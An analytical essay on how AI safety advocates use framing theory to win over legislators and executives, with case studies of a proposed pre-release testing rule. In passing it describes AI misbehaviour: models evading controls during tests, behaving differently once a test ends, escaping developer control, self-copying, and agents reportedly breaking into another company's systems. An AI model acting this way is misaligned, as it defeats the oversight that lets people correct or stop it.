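# How advocates frame AI safety arguments to win over policymakers and industry leaders

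## What framing is and how to choose among the four tactics

Framing is presenting an issue so that an audience sees a particular problem, cause and remedy. AI safety advocates do this often. They want to keep AI systems from doing serious harm through misuse, accidents or loss of control (when people can no longer correct or stop a system). The measures they ask for usually need the consent of someone outside their circle, such as a legislator, civil servant or company executive. That person is often a neutral actor, someone who could help or hinder a proposal but has not taken a side.

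In the 1980s, sociologists studying peace groups, religious movements and neighbourhood associations named four tactics for fitting an argument to an audience: frame bridging, frame amplification, frame extension and frame transformation. None of their cases concerned AI, so applying the theory to AI is always an extrapolation, and some parts apply better than others.

### What a frame is

In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman described frames as "schemata of interpretation" with which people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what goes on around them. Students of social movements took the idea from him. A passer-by who sees two men grappling on a pavement has to decide whether it is a fight, a game or a film shoot before deciding whether to help. Similarly, when a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, one official sees a faulty product, another sees a careless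 user, and a third sees a technology that its makers do not fully control. Each will send the file to a different department.

Goffman studied how people make sense of events for themselves. Scholars of social movements then studied people who deliberately shape how others make sense of events. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews that literature and describes activists' frames as simplified accounts of the world, meant to recruit supporters, win over bystanders and discourage opponents. Bystanders are much like neutral actors, so the theory can also help people who lobby.

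A frame is a way of presenting an issue that defines what the problem is, who or what causes it, and what should be done. Ryan and Gamson, in *Are Frames Enough?*, call it a "thought organizer" because it emphasizes some facts and leaves others out. People also negotiate frames with each other, so a legislator who takes up an argument about AI will probably change it before repeating it in public.

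### Rewording the facts and choosing among them

Researchers use the word "framing" for two quite different things, and mixing them up leads to inflated claims about the power of wording.

Equivalency framing changes the wording but keeps the facts the same. In the standard demonstration, from *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group saw the same programmes described by deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In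 this group, 22% took the certain option, a drop of 50 percentage points, although every option saves 200 people on average. Similarly, a report on an AI model could state that it refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests or that it complied with five.

In emphasis framing, the advocate stresses different considerations. For example, an advocate might argue that independent tests would keep attack tools away from criminals, or that they would stop reckless companies from undercutting careful ones. These claims need separate evidence, since either could be true while the other is false. Most advocacy uses emphasis framing, because lobbyists usually have to choose which reason to give each person and seldom need to word the same fact in two ways.

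The swing from 72% to 22% is therefore a poor guide to how a minister will respond to a change of message. The students had no new information, whereas a minister who becomes more supportive of independent tests after hearing about criminals has heard a new reason, and may be right to be persuaded by it. Emphasis framing also raises different ethical questions, namely whether the stressed reason is true and whether it supports the proposed measure.

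### The three tasks of a frame

A made-up proposal, the test rule, will illustrate the rest of the theory. Under this rule, a new model from a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable AI models) must pass an independent body's tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. If it fails, the company fixes it and tries again. Framing changes the argument for the rule to suit the listener, but not the rule itself. An advocate who weakens the rule to please a listener, say by letting companies run their own tests, is making a concession, and calling that framing hides what the advocate gave up.

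Benford and Snow divide framing into three tasks. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, on her *Soc 924* course page, traces this scheme to John Wilson's 1973 textbook *Social Movements*. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and its cause, for example that developers grade their own models. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy, for example that an outside body should do the grading. Motivational framing gives a reason to act, for example that the next generation of models will be out before the legislature sits again.

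People who agree on a problem may still disagree about its cause. Benford found that peace groups in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s fought bitterly over whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states or one of the superpowers. AI safety advocates can likewise blame the technology, the companies, the market or the rivalry between states. Their choice matters because, in the limited research that Benford and Snow could find, a diagnosis tended to narrow the range of remedies that looked reasonable. Blaming careless companies leads almost directly to the test rule, whereas if the cause is a race between states, a domestic test looks irrelevant or even like a handicap, and a treaty seems better.

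Reasons to act can also work against each other. Benford heard disarmament activists give four: the threat is severe, it is urgent, action can succeed, and action is a duty. As the activists stressed severity and urgency, they became less confident that action could succeed, and they relied on a sense of duty to keep going. They were committed campaigners, not officials, but an advocate who describes an overwhelming danger and then asks for a test should expect to be asked whether a test could be enough.

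### Why some frames resonate

A frame can cover all three tasks and still not resonate with its audience. Resonance is how credible and important a frame seems to a given audience, and Benford and Snow divide credibility and importance into three parts each.

Credibility depends partly on consistency, both among an advocate's claims and between those claims and the advocate's conduct. A group is inconsistent if it calls untested models too dangerous to release but sells early access to them. Operation Rescue, a US anti-abortion group, had the same problem when its tactics clashed with its talk of non-violence. Credibility also has an empirical part, which is whether the advocate can point to something in the world that the audience will see as evidence. A log of a model evading its controls during a test will be more persuasive than a thought experiment. Sociologists use the term "empirical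 credibility" to mean apparent fit with the evidence, so a false claim can have plenty of it. The speaker matters as well. Peace groups brought former members of the defence establishment, among them Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, to their rallies and press conferences. For the test rule, the counterpart would be someone who used to run safety testing at a frontier developer.

Importance, or "salience", has three parts. Centrality is how much the values in the frame matter to the audience. For a defence committee, national security matters more than consumer choice. Experiential commensurability is how well the frame fits the audience's daily experience. A hospital manager who has lived through a ransomware attack does not need to be told what a more capable attacker could do. Narrative fidelity is how well the frame fits the stories a society already tells about itself, as when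 an advocate compares the test rule to crash tests for cars or trials for new drugs.

Benford and Snow present all six propositions as hypothetical. They found little research on consistency and no direct test of the relative importance of centrality, though many case studies supported the point about cultural fit. Valocchi (1996) was an exception. It traced the "rights" frame of the US civil rights movement to internal battles decided by who controlled the funding, who had the favour of political elites, and whom those elites repressed. Anyone who sees an AI safety argument succeed with policymakers should check for the same influences before crediting its wording.

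### The four tactics and a rule for choosing

Frame alignment means linking an advocate's account of an issue to an audience's interests, values and beliefs. *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986) identifies four ways to do this, each suited to an audience with a different starting position.

Frame bridging links the argument to a compatible concern that the audience already holds but has not connected to it. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund linked their case to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Benford and Snow suspected that bridging was among the most common tactics, but admitted that hardly anyone had studied it systematically.

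Frame amplification strengthens a value or belief that the audience already holds but does not act on. Slogans such as "We Shall Overcome" help by making one element of a larger case stand out. The tactic seems particularly relevant to movements that rely on supporters very unlike the people who stand to benefit. A legislator who spends political capital on the test rule for the public's sake is somewhat like such a supporter.

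In frame extension, advocates widen their own case to include concerns that matter to the audience but were not central to their programme. Gerhards and Rucht (1992), who studied the West German campaigns, proposed that a frame covering more problems can address more social groups, provided that people can plausibly connect the problems to one another. But in the Catholic liturgical movement and the disarmament movement, extension set off quarrels over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. In the nineteenth-century US labour movement, constituents stretched the frame to a point that the leaders found unpalatable.

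Advocates use frame transformation to replace an audience's existing understanding when that understanding conflicts with their argument. By 2000, few studies of social movements had dealt with this tactic explicitly. One of those few followed a Black feminist collective that set out to overturn myths about rape. Its members cited FBI statistics and social science research, since listeners who believe the opposite of a claim will want evidence from a source they accept.

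A rule for choosing follows from these definitions: find out what the audience now believes, and use the tactic that fits the gap.

| What a listener might say about the test rule | What stands between the listener and the argument | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| "My worry is attacks on the power grid. What does this have to do with it?" | A concern with no link to AI | Bridging |
| "Yes, it's a real risk. We'll get to it." | A dormant belief | Amplification |
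| "Nothing in this touches the people who elect me." | A missing interest | Extension |
| "Tests slow our companies down, and that is the real danger." | A contrary belief | Transformation |

The rule is a deduction rather than an experimental finding, but it suggests an order in which to try the tactics, because some require more change than others. With bridging, nobody has to change their mind. With amplification, the audience has to care more, and with extension, the advocates have to take on new commitments. Transformation requires the most change, because the audience has to give up a belief. An advocate should therefore try the less demanding tactics first, unless the audience holds a contrary belief, in which case the advocate must first answer it or find a way around it. For example, a minister who suspects that large companies use testing rules to keep out small ones will take a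 stronger warning about dangerous models as another attempt to do so.

Finding out which row applies is dull work. It means reading the person's votes, speeches and committee questions, and asking.

Real campaigns mix the tactics. In Ontario, campaigners lobbied the provincial government to fund separate religious schools. They presented religion as a culture in need of protection, which tied their cause to the province's growing support for multiculturalism, and they also argued that parents should be free to choose a school. Davies (1999), who analysed the campaign, pointed out that this combination let them assert group and individual rights together. It could count as two bridges or as a bridge and an amplification, because the categories have no sharp boundaries, but the label matters little as long as the advocate has read the audience correctly.

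### Neutral actors and the steps of adoption

People are neutral for different reasons. A backbencher may never have heard of the test rule. A civil servant may know it well but keep quiet because the job requires it. An executive at a bank that buys AI services may be waiting to see what the rule costs. None of them has taken a side on the rule, but each may hold firm views on related subjects, such as regulation in general, so an advocate can encounter contrary beliefs even among neutral people.

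Some evidence suggests that addressing a wider audience early helps advocates. Walsh and colleagues (1993) studied local disputes over waste incinerators and concluded that protesters' early framing for wider publics (recycling rather than "not in my back yard", for example) may matter more to the outcome than the host community's economic position, organisation or discontent, or the size of the plant.

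Winning a neutral actor over is a matter of degree. Adoption, the taking up of an argument, has five steps in rising order of commitment:

1. Attention: a committee chair puts the test rule on the agenda.
2. Use of the language: a minister talks about "independent testing" in a speech.
3. A public stance: the minister declares that frontier models should pass such a test before release.
4. A voluntary commitment: a frontier developer promises to submit its next model to an outside tester.
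5. A binding rule: the legislature enacts the test rule, with a penalty for breaking it.

An audience that takes one step does not automatically take the next. A minister can easily borrow an advocate's language without acting on it, and a company may offer a voluntary commitment precisely to head off a binding rule. An advocate who counts either as a victory may have changed what people say without changing policy. Telling whether policy has changed takes evidence from draft bills and budgets as well as speeches.

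### Where the theory is weak

Snow and colleagues used field research on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighbourhood movements to study why people take part. They argued that some form of alignment is necessary for participation, but did not claim that it is sufficient. Officials and executives are not joining a movement. They answer to voters, party leaders, shareholders and lawyers, and one of them may accept the whole case for the test rule and still vote against it.

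Benford and Snow found few systematic studies of whether framing helps movements get what they want. The exception they name is Cress and Snow (2000), which compared 15 organisations of homeless people in eight US cities and considered framing, organisation, tactics and politics as possible explanations for what each group achieved. This kind of study is much more relevant to AI safety advocates than research on how people come to join protests.

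Benford (1997), one of the theory's founders, made a more damaging complaint in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*. Researchers, he wrote, tend to start from a successful mobilisation, work backward to the frames the activists used, and assume that those frames caused the success. They seldom study frames that failed, so they can't tell whether a frame worked or was merely in use while something else worked. Studies of counter-frames, the rival presentations opponents use to weaken an argument, have the same circularity, because researchers identify the more resonant frame by looking at which side won. Survey researchers have since tested frame alignment against people's decisions to join protests. This reduces the circularity, but findings about joining protests may not apply to committee votes.

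Benford also listed dozens of frames that researchers had named, including "killer drunk," "feuding neighbors" and "devil's bargain" frames, and concluded that the term had become a cliché. He found essentially no operational definitions, meaning agreed procedures that would lead two researchers to classify the same speech in the same way. This affects the choice rule because two advocates can meet the same indifferent official and disagree about whether the obstacle is a dormant belief or a missing interest, and the theory includes no test to settle the disagreement.

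Oliver and Johnston (2000), in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research*, object that scholars confuse frames with ideologies. They define an ideology as a coherent system of ideas that combines a theory of society with values and norms about what should change, and a frame as the way people position an issue in public. Their best example is the US abortion debate, in which one side spoke of a fetus's right to life and the other of a woman's right to control her own life. The two sides had opposed ideologies but shared a civil rights frame. The same could easily happen with AI. Two senators may both praise "independent testing", one because she wants the testing rule and the other because he wants a light national test that would displace stricter state laws.

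Oliver and Johnston also think that the theory makes persuasion look too much like marketing, with leaders putting the right spin on an issue to suit beliefs that they treat as fixed. They grant that this picture captures something true about the United States in the 1990s. But it leaves out the slower work of reasoning and educating, an omission that matters most for transformation. One good briefing with figures may change an official's loosely held opinion that AI tests are expensive. A conviction that government should leave business alone is harder to change because it is part of an ideology, which the official has probably been defending for decades.

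Some advocates don't want their arguments to resonate with their audience. Ferree (2003) compared feminist arguments about abortion in the United States and Germany. According to the summary on Oliver's course page, ideas that resonate in one country are radical in the other, and some speakers prefer the radical position. An AI safety advocate can likewise state an unwelcome position in full, expecting to lose the vote this year but hoping to change what people are willing to discuss.

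## Bridging: linking AI risk to concerns officials already have

An advocate can bridge from AI risk to a concern that an official already holds in three steps:

1. Find a concern on which the official has both the authority to act and the habit of acting. Many legislators worry about AI in private but sit on committees that have no power over it.
2. State the feature that AI shares with that concern, narrowly enough for the official to check it and repeat it.
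3. Work out what people normally do about the older concern, because the official will probably reach for the same remedy.

The third step is easy to skip. Suppose a legislator who worries about attacks on the power grid sits on an energy committee that oversees grid operators and has ordered security upgrades before. The shared feature is easy to explain, since a model that is good at finding flaws in software can find them in the software that runs substations. But the committee's usual remedies are to make operators patch their systems and to pass them warnings in confidence, and neither affects the company that builds the model. The legislator may be fully convinced of the risk and still draft a bill about firewalls. To win support for the test rule, the advocate needs a further argument, for instance that checking one model before release is easier than protecting every substation afterwards.

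### Pandemics and nuclear war

The best-known bridge in AI safety is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It holds that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, and it names pandemics and nuclear war as examples. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors who study pandemics or nuclear technology also signed.

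The shared feature here is scale. The sentence doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction or ask for a particular law, so it has almost no diagnosis and only the outline of a remedy. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to open up discussion and let experts see how many others shared their concern. The sentence's brevity probably also helped to collect signatures, since executives who would have fought over a licensing scheme could all agree to it.

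The press release went further than the sentence by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in its headline. The signatories had asked only for AI to be a priority alongside nuclear war, which a person could support while thinking the risk much smaller. Dan Hendrycks, the organisation's director, said the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and needed to put the same level of effort into reducing the risk from AI.

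Officials handle pandemics and nuclear weapons differently, however. Health officials watch for outbreaks, stockpile supplies and pay for vaccines. Nuclear officials negotiate treaties and inspect sites, but they also maintain arsenals and guard secrets. An official who accepts the comparison can follow any of these precedents, including some that would dismay the people who signed.

AI also differs from pandemics and nuclear weapons. Pandemics have killed millions of people and physicists know how a warhead works, but nobody has seen AI cause an extinction. A treaty that limits warheads is a poor template for AI, because AI is not a single object that inspectors could count and companies also use it for ordinary tasks such as answering customers' emails. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for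 AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a specific weapon, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military uses.

Advocates mostly use the statement to start a conversation. Leticia García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recommends showing legislators the list of signatories, so that the claim comes from famous scientists and company heads instead of an unknown lobbyist. Some listeners reply that the company heads are promoting their own product. The Los Angeles Times also asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy, in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

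That is a decent answer to doubts about motives. But an official can accept that the signatories are sincere and still ask how the extinction would come about, which the statement doesn't explain. The statement can put AI on an agenda, the first step of adoption, but the later steps require another argument.

### Drugs, aircraft and bridges

The comparison with other dangerous industries does lead to a policy. García Martínez, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, sets it out as two premises and a conclusion:

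- AI is comparable to other high-risk sectors.
- High-risk sectors are subject to strict safety standards.
- Therefore AI should be subject to strict safety standards.

Her examples are bridges, which must withstand several times the heaviest expected load; drugs, which go through several phases of trials; and aircraft, which a regulator must certify before they carry passengers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, added nuclear power and sandwiches in his *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee in 2023. Food safety experts had assured him that far more regulations apply to sandwiches than to AI systems. He argued that in all these industries, the provider has to show that the product meets set safety criteria before selling it, and he accepted that a provider who can't show this can't sell the product.

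Whether the argument works depends on what "comparable" means. On one reading, the conclusion is that developers, rather than the public, should carry the burden of proof. That only requires AI to be like drugs and aircraft in that it could do serious harm and the people exposed to it can't check it for themselves. Frontier models seem to meet both conditions.

A more ambitious reading is that AI should pass the same kind of test as a bridge, but this requires the two to be much more alike. Engineers know the main ways a bridge can fail, such as overload, metal fatigue and wind, and can calculate how far a design is from each, but nobody can do this for a large AI model.

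Russell acknowledges that AI now differs from aeronautics. He told the senators that the two were similar for most of AI's history, when engineers built systems from parts they understood and could usually predict whether a change would improve them. That changed with deep learning, in which a network with billions of adjustable numbers learns from data. Russell's research group studied programs that play the board game Go and were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. An average human player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play. The programs would have passed a test of ordinary playing strength by an enormous margin, but that margin would not have protected them against this style.

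He also admitted that nobody knows how to write a useful criterion that would prohibit only the systems that pose an existential risk. Taken strictly, the analogy supports a much harsher policy than the test rule. If developers must prove that a model is safe, and nobody knows what the proof would look like, they can't release it. Some advocates would welcome that result. Those who want only the test rule should say so early, because a legislator who works out the implication may otherwise assume they wanted a ban all along.

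Russell's interim proposal is closer to the test rule. Regulators would list unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, and remove from the market any system that showed them. He calls such requirements necessary but not sufficient. An advocate should be equally modest about the test rule, since a pass means only that the testers did not find the behaviours they looked for.

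Drugs are a better comparison than bridges because regulators approve some drugs on trial evidence without fully understanding how they work. The comparison is still imperfect, since a model that recognised a test might behave differently once it was over, which a drug cannot do. Drug approval also controls what reaches the market, but an AI system could escape its developer's control inside the company, months before release. Advocates who worry about that would do better to point to nuclear plants or high-security biology laboratories, where the rules cover the work as well as the product.

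Opponents can also attack the premise about existing standards, as García Martínez notes, by arguing that those standards are excessive. A legislator who thinks slow drug approvals cause deaths will see "regulate AI like drugs" as a threat. Russell's comparison with restaurants might work better for this legislator. He says a US restaurant needs about ten permits, yet roughly 50,000 new ones still open every year. The comparison is limited, though, because restaurant inspectors know what violations look like and AI inspectors may not.

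García Martínez also warns that discussing an example can shift the conversation to the example's own field. One example is enough for a short meeting.

### National security and the renamed institutes

Framing AI risk as a national security issue appeals to officials with large budgets and long experience of preparing for events that may never happen. Misuse needs little reframing, since a model that helps someone build a weapon or attack a power grid is a security threat in the ordinary sense. Loss of control needs more explanation because there may be no enemy. In a memo to a US advisory committee, Larsen (2023), then head of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, presented both misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend) and deliberate weaponisation as threats to national security.

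Governments have since adopted much of this language. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He told the UK Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that its work did not focus on freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said in the ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* that it had focused on security from the start.

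The remit did change, though. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which the UK government set up with the Home Office, and new partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. It also lost its focus on wider effects on society, which its earlier remit had covered alongside crime and security, as The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported. Michael Birtwistle, a critic quoted there, feared that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle would now go unaddressed. Both accounts may be right, since security could have been the main priority all along and still have left room for other work.

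It is less clear what happened to loss of control. At the same conference, Kyle warned that losing oversight and control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". But ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained the new name with examples that all involved people misusing the technology: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

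The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Security dominates the remit that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced, although the new name includes neither "safety" nor "security". The centre would test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with companies, and it would assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. Lutnick also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

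Both governments kept their testers when the language changed, but this is not good evidence that advocates' framing worked. Ministers chose the new names themselves, partly to look friendly to industry, and they may have settled the testers' remits before choosing the words.

### Secrecy, speed and rivalry

The main drawback of linking AI risk to an existing concern is that the usual remedies for that concern come with it. Security officials, for example, classify information, try to move faster than their opponents, and see other states as rivals. These habits make sense against an enemy, but each can undermine a policy that depends on open scrutiny, patience and agreement with other countries.

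In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early warning about the dangers of talking about AI as a race and of an actual race, including incentives to cut corners on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. They also looked for ways to frame the development of powerful AI that would encourage collaboration. They thought the race was partly real, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and states were announcing plans for global leadership. They argued from incentives rather than measurements, but some people inside the security world reached similar conclusions. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argued that the arms-race story misread the risks of AI and created new ones.

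*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory of securitisation, the process by which leaders present an issue as a threat and an audience accepts extraordinary measures against it. According to the paper, abstract threats meet little resistance because people have no direct experience to compare them with, and security agencies can then classify information and restrict who takes part. The security frame may therefore persuade an audience partly because the audience cannot check it, which should make advocates uncomfortable.

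*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that officials and companies in the United States and China use security arguments against regulation. They treat temporary risks to privacy and security as acceptable in exchange for a lasting lead.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 is the best recent case for studying all three drawbacks, because its subject is almost the same as the test rule's. Under the order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

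Officials use a classified benchmark to determine which models the executive order covers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. They finalised the testing framework in August but still had not published it on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. There is a good reason to keep some of the details secret, since a public list of hacking tests could help a developer train a model to pass them, but outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests are.

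The order also reflects pressure not to slow companies down. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* describes lobbying against it by industry and by David Sacks, an adviser to the president. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

Rivalry with China affected the timing of the executive order. CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models* reported that President Trump had refused to sign a previous version in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The rivalry had also come up in Congress. OpenAI and Anthropic gave House committee staff classified briefings on what their models could do in cyber-attacks, and the sessions also covered Chinese copying of American models, according to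 Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

The security frame made the companies' and Trump's objections easy to state, because an advocate who has argued from national strength has already accepted it as the standard. But the frame did not necessarily cause all this, since companies would have lobbied against a 90-day wait under any description, and Trump worried about China before anyone proposed the order.

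### The case for the security frame

Some advocates would reply that the security frame is accurate. If a model can find flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run on, it is a security matter, and it would be strange to avoid the word because of how others might use it. They can also argue that security policy has a long tradition of restraint. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests even though they had missiles aimed at each other.

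Malo Bourgon's *Written statement* to a US Senate forum (2023) takes the security argument as far as calling for restraints on the United States itself. Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, centred his case on loss of control. He suggested that companies test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government, which could stop development if it identified a national security emergency. He also proposed an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. Members would concentrate advanced chips in a limited number of monitored sites, with no exceptions for any government or military.

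The executive order gives this reply some support. The same administration revoked President Biden's AI safety order within hours of taking office (Tom's Hardware, *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, 2026), but less than a year and a half later it adopted pre-release testing on security grounds. Events caused much of this change. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. But officials still needed a way to understand what Mythos meant, and they already accepted security as a concern.

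The order they adopted falls well short of the test rule. Participation is voluntary, mandatory licensing is ruled out, and a company does not have to fix a model that performs badly. The order gives officials a first look at new models without any power to block their release, which is what some of them had wanted.

The claim about international agreements is harder to judge. Larsen and Bourgon both want cooperation among willing countries, and both would use chip export controls against the rest. Larsen wrote that the controls should "cripple" the ability of uncooperative countries to build advanced AI. A government outside the coalition might well see that as an attempt to keep it weak. The security frame can support an agreement, but advocates have to argue for one explicitly, because a defence committee is unlikely to propose one unprompted.

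### The test rule for a defence-minded legislator

A version of the test rule for a member of a defence committee might run like this:

"A hostile state doesn't have to build an AI that can shut down our power grid if it can rent one from an American company. Today that company decides for itself whether the model is safe to sell. This bill would have an independent body check first, and a model that fails would go back to be fixed."

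This follows the first two steps. The committee has the authority and the habit, and the shared feature is an attacker's access to a dangerous capability. The rule itself is unchanged, but the legislator is likely to propose amendments that keep the test results secret, exempt models built for the armed forces, and shorten the tests if a rival is about to release something better.

The restatement also leaves out half of the rule. The tests are supposed to cover dangerous behaviour as well as dangerous abilities, but the pitch is only about abilities in the wrong hands. A legislator who accepts the pitch could conclude that a model is safe if trustworthy people own it, even though trustworthy people can also lose control of a model. An American developer could beat every rival, keep its model away from every spy, and still be unable to correct or stop it.

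The advocate can restore the missing half by bridging to another military concern, the rule that weapons must respond only to lawful orders: "The tests would also check whether the model obeys its own operators, because a system that ignores orders is dangerous whoever owns it." Officers already worry about equipment that acts without authorisation, and their usual remedies include testing it first and keeping a way to shut it down. The advocate can also use this argument to oppose the exemption for military models, whose disobedience could do the most damage.

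## Amplification: making a known risk credible and pressing

An official who says "It's a real risk, and we'll get to it" already agrees with the advocate, so a fuller explanation of the risk is unlikely to help. The official needs a reason to put the risk ahead of other priorities. Snow and colleagues distinguish between amplifying a value, which is something the audience thinks is worth protecting, and amplifying a belief, which is something the audience thinks is true.

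### Values and beliefs

Nearly every legislator wants to protect children and hold powerful companies to account. Advocates need to show that one of these values is at stake in a particular decision. For example, a legislator who has spent years demanding that banks answer for their losses may see the test rule as the same demand on another industry. The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners, recommends leading with justice, with words such as "Everyone deserves to be treated fairly and protected from harm".

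The trouble is that almost nobody opposes such values. An official can agree that children deserve protection and still vote for any bill, or for none.

Beliefs explain more of the delay. The three that matter most are that the harm is serious, that someone is responsible for it, and that action can work. An official who is unsure about the harm will say that the danger is years away. One who is unsure about responsibility will leave the matter to the companies, and one who doubts that action can work will say that no law would make a difference. Each doubt calls for different evidence, so the advocate has to find out which one is causing the delay. The advocate also needs to have the facts right, because the belief being strengthened could be false.

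Naming who is responsible seems to help. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, found that frames resonated more with protest participants when they blamed a specific person or organisation than when they blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. This suggests that "OpenAI lost control of its agents" should do better than "competitive pressure erodes safety". But the people studied had already decided to protest, and an official may be warier of naming a company that employs people in the district.

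### The Engagious dial tests

In the summer of 2026, Engagious, an American message-testing firm, tried to make severe AI risks credible to sceptical members of the public. It used dial tests, in which people register their reactions moment by moment as they listen to a script. The firm then asks why a passage did or didn't move them, as it explains in *We solve messaging challenges*.

The first round took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm recommends a script in this order:

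1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. An emerging problem: the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government measures: tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch" for emergencies, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to legislate if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

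Engagious had expected that a script could start with worries people already had, use the resulting credibility to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. In the first round, the part on catastrophic risks was the weakest. It cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

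Engagious does not explain the difference. Party loyalty alone does not explain it well, since Musk campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024. Conservatives may have trusted technology executives less in general, or they may have wanted something firmer than a prediction. The second round is consistent with the latter. Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and the firm reports that the future problems no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. In framing theory's terms, the first script relied on the speakers' credibility and the second on empirical credibility.

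The second script also replaced the claim that AI was "making people dumber" with the claim that it was "dehumanizing", which scored much better, slightly more so with liberals. Participants had not accepted the first claim because those who used AI did not think it had made them dumber, although many worried about children's education. "Dehumanizing" appeals to a value and is much harder to disprove than a factual claim that listeners can check against their own experience. That may be part of its attraction.

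Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Liberals also liked the measures, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

### Why the tests give no effect size

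Engagious did not publish its group sizes, dial scores or sponsor's name. The "sizable persuasive effect" is therefore the firm's own judgement, and readers cannot tell who paid for the research.

The main problem, which larger groups would not have solved, is that Engagious had no control group. To estimate an effect size, researchers randomly assign some people to hear a message and others to hear another script or none, then compare their responses. Engagious instead compared two rounds. For the second, it replaced the executives with the incident and "dumber" with "dehumanizing", and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. That round also took place two to three weeks later, after more news about AI. Any of these differences could have affected how participants responded.

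Chance can also make one script look better than another. Suppose that 13 of 20 people would find either of two scripts convincing, and a researcher splits the 20 at random into two groups of ten, one for each script. The groups will differ by at least three convinced people about 35% of the time, even though the scripts work equally well. Members of a focus group also hear one another, so one person's alarm can spread to the others.

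The tests are still useful for finding out what people object to and how they word their objections. A researcher using a questionnaire might never have learned that the word "dumber" insulted the listener.

In the first round, participants supported all six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, which complicates the case for amplification. The Hugging Face story may therefore have done little to increase support for the measures, though it could have added urgency. Engagious does not report whether participants would put AI ahead of other issues, which an advocate facing a busy official would most like to know.

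### The Hugging Face incident in Congress

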